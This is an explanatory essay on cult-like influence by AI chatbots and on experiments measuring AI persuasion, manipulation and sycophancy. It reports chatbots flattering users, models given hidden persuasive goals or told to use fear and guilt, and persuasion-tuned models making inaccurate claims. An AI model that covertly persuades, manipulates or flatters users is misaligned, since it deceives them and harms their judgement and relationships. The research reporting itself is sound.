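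Part of Weber's account of charisma fits AI-centred groups well. He held that charisma depends on how followers regard the leader, so a chatbot wouldn't need a mind to have it. A chatbot can also repeatedly prove its abilities to followers. If it fixes someone's broken program, that person has good reason to trust it about programming, and may also come to trust what it says about the universe.

The duty to obey fits chatbots much less well. A chatbot mostly gives advice, and users who dislike an answer can ask for another. Weber wrote that no prophet thinks his special quality depends on what the masses think of him, but developers train chatbots partly on users' approval. When a sycophantic chatbot tells a user that they have a cosmic mission, it may be following the user's lead. The anthropologist Webb Keane makes a similar point in the University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the altar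 of AI*, saying that people readily give AI a god-like authority but may find that it only reflects them.

In Weber's terms, most chatbots have influence rather than authority. A chatbot would come closer to authority if a user followed a persona's instructions because the persona gave them, even when they seemed wrong. Shipley's argument makes this plausible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

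Definitions of a cult are easier to apply when a human leader uses a chatbot. Someone who interprets the chatbot's messages for others, or secretly writes its instructions, can have charismatic authority in the ordinary sense, with the chatbot serving as an oracle.

### Lifton's criteria for one user alone

Lifton's criteria describe an environment, so we can apply them without deciding who the leader is. For example, we could apply them to a man who lives alone and talks to one AI persona for several hours a day, and who has told nobody about it. He and the persona have developed a theory that consciousness is a kind of wave.

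Three of the criteria can be met without anyone else:

- **Sacred science.** The chatbot can supply equations and spiritual meaning in the same answer, giving him what Lifton describes as an apparent union of the mystical and the logical. No one forbids him to question the theory, but he may become afraid to.
- **Loading the language.** The model builds on his own favourite words, so the two can quickly develop a private vocabulary. This becomes loaded in Lifton's sense if a phrase such as "that's just your old frequency" ends every doubt. Jargon alone is not enough, since every group has some.
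- **Doctrine over person.** If he says that he feels exhausted and frightened, the chatbot can explain this as a stage of his awakening. It can reinterpret his childhood memories in the same way.

A chatbot can produce the effect of mystical manipulation without quite meeting Lifton's definition. The man may feel that the universe has chosen him, and the feeling may seem spontaneous although the chatbot encouraged it. But Lifton meant manipulation that people direct from above for a higher purpose, and nobody is doing this to the man unless someone has instructed the model to manipulate him.

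Lifton's "demand for purity" criterion depends on guilt and shame about falling short, so a flattering chatbot can't really meet it. The chatbot might divide humanity into the awakened and the sleeping, but it will probably assure the user that they are among the awakened. A persona that constantly criticised the user could produce guilt and shame, though the user could also ask it to stop or delete it.

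The cult of confession largely requires other people. The man may tell the chatbot his worst secrets, and the software may store them, but chatbots don't usually demand confessions or make him perform them before others. Dispensing of existence also requires other people. The chatbot can tell him that unbelievers don't matter, but he has no community from which it could expel him.

Milieu control matters most, because Lifton considered it the basis of the rest. A chatbot can suggest to the man that his sister won't understand, and it can take up hours in which he might have seen her. If he does most of his thinking in the chat, it may also shape what Lifton calls a person's communication with himself. But it can't stop him from reading a newspaper or answering his sister's calls, and he can close the app without anyone coming after him. Full milieu control would require people who could watch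 or isolate him, such as a partner who shares his beliefs or a group with rules about outsiders.

A lone user can therefore come under several of the intellectual pressures that Lifton describes but few of the social ones. Similarly, some items in the BITE model, such as beatings and imprisonment, require other people, but a heavy user might match a few others, such as spending long hours on "self indoctrination including the Internet".

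### Philosophical vertigo

Lifton's criteria describe pressures on people but don't fully explain why someone would believe a persona's claims. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, suggest that AI is loosening the standards people use to decide what is real. They call this "philosophical vertigo" and divide it into three parts. In ontological shock, people quickly revise their ideas about what kinds of beings exist. In epistemic destabilisation, they stop agreeing on what counts as evidence and whom to trust. In affective saturation, everything feels urgent and meaningful, as if a huge change were about to happen.

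They propose two ways this could develop. One is public and can affect people who never use a chatbot. For example, a family may see advertisements for AI companions, hear warnings about faked voices and read that a famous scientist thinks a chatbot is conscious. The other is private, through long conversations with a chatbot, which may change both a person's particular beliefs and how they form beliefs. The two could reinforce each other. Someone who has heard serious people debate machine consciousness may be more willing to believe a persona that claims to be conscious.

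Pollak and colleagues see similarities to guru-student relationships, high-control groups and coercive partners. In each, an intimate bond combines with unequal power and too little checking against outside reality. They also draw on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann's work on how invisible beings come to feel real. In some charismatic churches, believers first experience the voice of God as their own and practise for months before it seems to come from outside. A chatbot provides the other side of the conversation immediately, with no pastor or fellow believer to notice if something goes wrong. Someone alone with a chatbot may therefore avoid a group's control but lack other people to restrain them.

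This paper is theoretical, and its evidence is largely analogies and findings from other studies. Nobody has yet measured philosophical vertigo, but the paper's hypotheses are at least partly testable. One is that younger people will more readily attribute sentience to AI, while older people who come to do so will find the change more unsettling. According to the paper's disclosures, Shanahan works for and owns shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Pollak and Morrin have received research funding from OpenAI.

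Pollak and colleagues' most useful point for defining cults concerns unusual beliefs. Psychiatrists judge whether a belief is a delusion partly by whether the person's culture shares it. Pollak and colleagues cite polling in which about 10% of adults believe that AI is already conscious, so that belief alone is a poor sign of illness. They suggest that psychiatrists may have to focus more on how a belief affects the person's life and wellbeing. They go too far when they suggest that the ability to identify delusions by their content may fall close to zero. People can still check whether a neighbour has poisoned the water, whatever they believe about AI consciousness.

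### A working definition of cult-like influence

A definition of a cult for research on AI should distinguish between unusual belief, control and harm. Influence is cult-like to the extent that a person, group or AI system restricts someone's conduct, information, thinking or feelings in ways that make it hard to doubt or leave, and this harms that person or others. Doubting or leaving may be hard because the person would lose friends, money or a home, or because they fear terrible consequences. In *Cults Today*, Lalich similarly places groups on a continuum of control, from less invasive to all-encompassing.

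Belief is not part of the definition. A woman who thinks her chatbot is conscious, but keeps her job and happily argues about it with friends, only holds an unusual belief. A sales company with ordinary beliefs could be cult-like if it cut recruits off from their families and ruined those who left.

A group that controls its members without harming them doesn't qualify as a cult either. A strict monastery may regulate its members' sleep, speech and reading, and leaving may be hard, but some monks flourish there. Establishing harm requires a comparison with similar people outside the group. Barker points out that two or three suicides in a movement prove little until someone compares its suicide rate with theirs.

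Harm can also occur without control. A parent who neglects their children because they can't stop talking to a flattering persona is dependent on it, but the influence isn't cult-like. It would become cult-like if the persona also pressured the parent not to doubt it or leave, for example by convincing them that it would die without them or that their sister's worries were an attack on their mission.

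## Experiments with a single persuasive conversation

A chatbot influences people mainly through what it writes, since it can't lock them up or keep their relatives away. Researchers have measured how far a single conversation can change someone's mind, typically by having participants discuss a political question for about ten minutes with a model instructed to persuade them.

### The standard design

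The largest set of these experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report testing 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK.

Each participant first rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that had none. In the conversations, the model had a position to argue for, and the participant had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten. Everyone then rated the statements again. As in the imaginary tax experiment, the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't show what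 percentage of people changed sides.

Conversation seems to persuade people more than a written message does. In the experiments in Science, some participants only read a 200-word argument by the same model. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading its text, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. However, the experiments in Science were much larger, so they could more reliably detect a gap of about three points.

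### What makes a model persuasive

Larger models persuade better, but differences in post-training may matter more. Across the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. The more persuasive version dates from 27 March 2025, four weeks before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew.

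The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how far each possible reply would shift the participant's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small version of Meta's Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, though it would first need a large stock of conversations.

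Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its arguments to each person, as many people fear. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. But the models had only the information that fits in a short questionnaire, so we can't infer much about a chatbot that has a record of what someone has confided in it over a year.

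The models also received different instructions on how to argue, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner listens sympathetically and swaps personal experiences. The best instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

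The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between the experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had post-trained. This is good evidence that information matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims on its own. An instruction to supply evidence may also change a model's tone, the length of its answers or its choice of arguments.

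The instruction doesn't make every model more persuasive either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same wording to newer models in an American experiment. It made little difference with Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. With GPT-4.1, the share of people taking the model's side rose by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction, compared with 17.1 without it.

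### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive set-ups made less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% with the same instruction. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

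The evidence suggests that the models do not persuade people by lying to them. When researchers told one large model to use invented information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. The inaccuracies probably arise because a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of solid ones and makes mistakes. If so, many of the false claims are accidental rather than deliberate.

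Participants can't easily protect themselves from inaccurate claims. In later experiments by some of the same researchers, participants were about as likely to feel that their partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

### Conspiracy theories

The clearest evidence that chatbots can persuade people of both truth and falsehood comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker found nearly all of a sample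 of the model's claims to be true, so the experiment comes close to the earlier example of a chatbot that corrects a false belief by fair means.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. The standard version argued for conspiracy theories almost as well as a version with its safety restrictions removed.

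Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory. This seems at odds with the finding that false claims don't make a model more persuasive on political issues. A likely explanation is that many true facts support each side of a dispute about taxes or housing, while few support the claim that the moon landing was faked, so a model that must stick to the truth has few arguments for it. If so, requiring accuracy would protect people from outlandish beliefs better than from one-sided political campaigning.

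### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on people before real elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Similar experiments followed before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

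The American conversations moved support towards the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, compares this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effect was largest among people who had opposed the candidate, and it was larger when the conversation was about policies than about the candidate's personality.

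The table shows answers to the more concrete question of how people would vote if the election were held that day. Each figure is the difference between the group whose chatbot supported the candidate and the group whose chatbot supported the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Gap in stated votes for the candidate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
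| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These gaps overstate what one campaign could gain, because they compare people whom chatbots pushed in opposite directions. The share of Canadians who said they would vote for Carney rose 5.0 points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported him. All of the figures also measure voting intentions, not votes.

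Effects were smaller in the American presidential race, perhaps because nearly everyone had already made up their mind about Trump. Effects exceeded 10 points in a related experiment on whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which fewer people probably had settled views.

Facts again seemed to matter, though not in every case. In Canada, stated votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a normal conversation but by only 2.5 when the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence. There was no clear difference for Carney. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

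### AI compared with human persuaders

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.09). In the imaginary tax experiment, where the standard deviation was 20 points, that would be about 0.4 points. The individual results differed by more than chance would explain, so one side did better in some comparisons even though the average difference was close to zero.

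Six months later, a much tougher contest had a different result. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policies they would argue about. Each debater did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. Participants then talked by text to either a debater or an AI model, without being told which.

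The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters train with the AI that had outperformed them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise with it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

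The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed. The gap was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. In the first round, debaters had written 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The AI's claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

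AI therefore seems to beat skilled debaters mainly by giving people more information in the time available, not by understanding them better or choosing its words more cleverly. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. It also made the conversations somewhat less enjoyable, which may have reduced the slower AI's influence.

This also helps to explain the result of the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which includes studies only up to May 2025. In seven of its 12 comparisons, people read a single fixed text instead of having a conversation. In five of those seven, the text was under 200 words and the AI was GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than the models the debaters faced. A short text gives AI no chance to use its speed, and a person with time to prepare can also write 200 good words. AI can therefore be more persuasive than people in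 a live exchange even if it is no better at writing a short message.

The model's age probably matters as well. Two of the 12 comparisons came from an earlier study by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, which found no clear difference between a chatbot and real campaign adverts. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, chatbots increased the share of people supporting a pro-immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. However, the chatbots also had more time to persuade people, because the video lasted a minute at most.

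None of these contests shows that AI is more persuasive than people in general. The human debaters were typing to strangers, so they couldn't use their voice, their face or an existing friendship to persuade. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers, which a campaigner could do. A doctor or a sister may still have far more influence than a stranger who presents 37 facts.

### How quickly the effects fade

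Most of the change in opinion disappears within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants in their 2025 experiments again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with the debaters. Of the participants, 2,782 rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points.

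Some people may have given a higher rating straight after the conversation because they thought the researchers wanted it. This could explain part of the drop. This effect is less likely to explain the 1.9 points that remained, since few people would try to please a researcher about a chat they had months earlier.

The conspiracy experiment is the exception, since its effect hadn't shrunk after two months. Perhaps people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a political question but rarely hear about a particular conspiracy theory again once they've stopped believing it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

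A short-lived effect can still matter if the conversation leads someone to act before it fades. If a campaign persuades a voter the day before an election, changing their mind back by the summer won't alter the result. Someone might also sign a contract or send an angry resignation letter before they change their mind.

### From opinion to action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. A model tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, for example to protect trees or to change the voting system, without revealing its aim. Those who agreed had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and accept emails from the organisation behind the petition. They could give up at any point, and only completed signatures counted. The control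 group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used newer models and other strategies. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation 8p more of their bonus for taking part. The effect on a tedious clicking task that raised money was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

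These are behaviour effects, meaning changes in what people do. The researchers also measured attitude effects, meaning changes in what people say they think. The set-ups that changed opinions more were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

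The instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures, which rose by 16.2 points. Signatures rose by 21.2 points when the model got people to plan exactly when and how they would act, and by 20.6 points when it led them through a series of growing commitments. A model that could mix all the techniques produced the largest increase, 23.7 points.

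Opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. This makes sense, because someone who already wants to protect trees has little room to change their mind but may never have got round to signing anything. A prompt to sign now might therefore influence them more than facts would.

This undermines the common assumption that whatever changes opinions most will also change behaviour most. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions. A regulator who tested chatbots this way might restrict the one that gives the most facts and overlook one that is better at getting people to act. A chatbot might change what people say without changing what they do, or leave their opinions alone but move them to do something they had only been considering.

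The second possibility matters for the flattering chatbots described earlier. A person who already suspects their colleagues or wants to stop taking their medication may need only a chatbot's encouragement to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so these experiments don't show how readily people would take such serious steps.

These results also don't prove that attitude effects and behaviour effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies to compare, the observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. All eight strategies also worked fairly well, which left few differences for attitude effects to predict. And the correlations compare strategies, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The safest conclusion is that researchers who want to know about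 behaviour have to measure it rather than infer it from attitudes.

In the last of the experiments that began with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers came from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

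### Paid attention

Nearly all of these participants had signed up for paid online surveys, often at about £12 an hour, and had agreed to read and answer what their partner wrote. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what a conversation can do once it has someone's attention. Comparisons between models, strategies and human persuaders are also trustworthy, because participants were randomly assigned and every group was equally committed to taking part.

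Such experiments can't show how many people would choose to have the conversation outside a study. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves the opinions of people who talk to it by 10 points, but only one voter in a hundred is willing to do so. The average opinion across all voters then moves by 0.1 points. Participants in the 2025 experiments kept talking for nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped after two turns and still been paid. But they had set aside time for a survey, so they may have been more willing to talk than someone who opens ChatGPT for a recipe.

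Attention can make a large difference to how much AI persuasion shifts opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a 2026 field experiment, one open conversation shifted opinions ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

Outside a survey, people also hear from the other side, and they may distrust the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics and was less convincing to people who thought it politically biased. A company or party that became known for using persuasive chatbots might therefore lose some of its influence.

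Other features of everyday use could make the influence stronger. Survey participants talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot about a topic someone else has chosen, whereas ordinary users bring up their own worries and come back the next day. Each new conversation might then add to the effect of the previous one before that effect fades, or people might get used to the chatbot's arguments and stop listening.

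## Experiments on manipulation, flattery and weeks of use

Researchers have run separate experiments on chatbots that exploit users' guilt, take their side in a quarrel or talk to them every day for a month. Experiments with a single political conversation reveal little about such chatbots.

### Instructing a model to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their position, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two investment funds they preferred, from 0 to 100. They then either talked to the model for at least five turns or read a set of cards, and rated their position again.

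The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose the policy or choose the riskier fund. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The control group read cards with six short arguments that all favoured the same option, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to a short one-sided text.

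Afterwards, participants could act on their views by agreeing to sign a petition or see an adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus to donate to a campaign, back their chosen investment or try a food supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The table shows some of the results. "Changed sides" includes only people who started on the side opposite the one the model or cards favoured.

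| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

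The model had its largest effect in finance, where it was far more persuasive than the cards under either instruction. In health, it changed more minds than the cards only when instructed to manipulate, and it made no clear difference to what people paid for. The differences in donations could also be due to chance.

The weak results in health may be due more to the model's behaviour and the cards it was compared with than to the topic. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health studies, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, also changed more minds than the cards about policy or finance did.

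### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how far people change as a result. To measure propensity, they had a second language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model was given only a goal. The version instructed to manipulate changed the minds of 49% of opponents, compared with 46% for the version given only a goal, a difference that could be due to chance.

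People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so where it maligned some other group or cast doubt on outside sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

Despite this finding, manipulative tactics may sometimes work. In health, the version instructed to manipulate changed the minds of 55% of opponents, compared with 41% for the version given only a goal, a difference clearly larger than chance would produce. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether tactics explain the difference. The counts are also imperfect. Although the checking model classified 95% of clear examples correctly, it agreed with human raters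 on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones.

A developer therefore can't assume that halving a model's appeals to guilt will halve its influence, and would have to measure the influence separately. The studies also don't show how much of the influence came from manipulation, because no group talked to a model that argued openly and honestly for the same position. Some people may have changed their minds about the funds because they learned something about investing.

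The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to become firmer in their views but more likely to sign up or pay for something. These comparisons combine the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they don't show that one population is easier to manipulate. They show that the countries responded differently to the tasks as a whole, perhaps because of different attitudes to petitions or small bonuses.

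### Flattering advice about quarrels

Chatbots often flatter people without being told to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

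The Decoder quotes an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins and asked whether this was all right. The most popular human answer explained that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how sycophantic answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, or to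 one that didn't endorse their actions.

Everyone then answered questions on a seven-point scale. After discussing their real conflicts, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.03 points (about 25%) further "in the right" than the others did (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). Both differences were larger in the imagined quarrels. In letters to the other person, 50% of people in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

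People still preferred the model that flattered them. They rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it only echoed their own view. This is direct evidence for the problem with training on user approval, because the answers people rated highest also left them less willing to reconcile.

The effect on people's judgement was about the same whether the answer had a warm or a neutral tone. People trusted the answer less when the researchers attributed it to an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them about as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. A warning that the chatbot tends to flatter might work better, but the experiments didn't test one.

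Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain how the flattery worked. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually needs to hear the other side, so leaving it out could weaken their reasoning even if everything in the reply is true.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, and no group received a neutral answer. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them surer. Nobody could check who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise.

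The word "dependence" in the paper's title is too strong. The paper measured whether people were willing to use a chatbot again after one conversation, which is very different from finding it hard to stop.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In ordinary use, people choose what to talk about, which makes it harder for a company to secretly change their opinions. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much harder in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

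The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and images, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants had four weeks to get used to it. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For 1,422 people, they gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot was to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.

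The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On a five-point scale, these effects are about 0.05 and 0.49 points. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have gained about 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21. The effect of the hidden arguments was small, but it narrowly passed the researchers' preregistered test, which was only for movement in the intended direction.

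One reason the effect was small is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-argument group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all groups. By the end, 60% of the hidden-argument group had encountered the subject at least once, though it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

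If the hidden instruction had no effect on the 40% who never encountered the subject of basic income, a rough estimate of its effect on the other 60% is the average effect divided by their share, 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. The assumption is plausible because the instruction concerned only basic income and should not have affected other conversations.

Velez and colleagues made a stricter adjustment that counted only people for whom the chatbot had argued the assigned side, since it sometimes mentioned basic income without doing so. This gave an estimate of 0.068, with an interval from zero to 0.136. The instruction raised the share of people for whom the chatbot argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points.

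On either estimate, the rarity of the subject explains only a small part of the gap. If the 60% had moved as far as the people who had an open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.60, or about 0.22, more than six times what the researchers found. The hidden arguments themselves must also have been weak. The passages about basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions didn't change by a larger amount.

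Timing may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many people in the other group had last met a hidden argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among those whose chatbot use had given an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the hidden effect was 0.099. This comparison is less reliable because people's own use of the chatbot determined who was included.

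The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because hidden persuasion had so little effect, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the effect would be about 0.12, still larger than that of hidden persuasion but no longer ten times as large.

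A side experiment on the same service suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. In July, before the basic-income study, the researchers randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot that secretly argued that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, then paid them to discuss the topic with it. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after nine. The researchers hadn't registered this test in advance, and it used a different topic and questions, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the others. But it shows that a chatbot can shift opinions without revealing its aim once people are discussing the relevant topic with it.

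A company could raise a subject more often or argue for longer, but its users would be more likely to notice. People who received even these brief arguments were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had sent about as many messages as everyone else.

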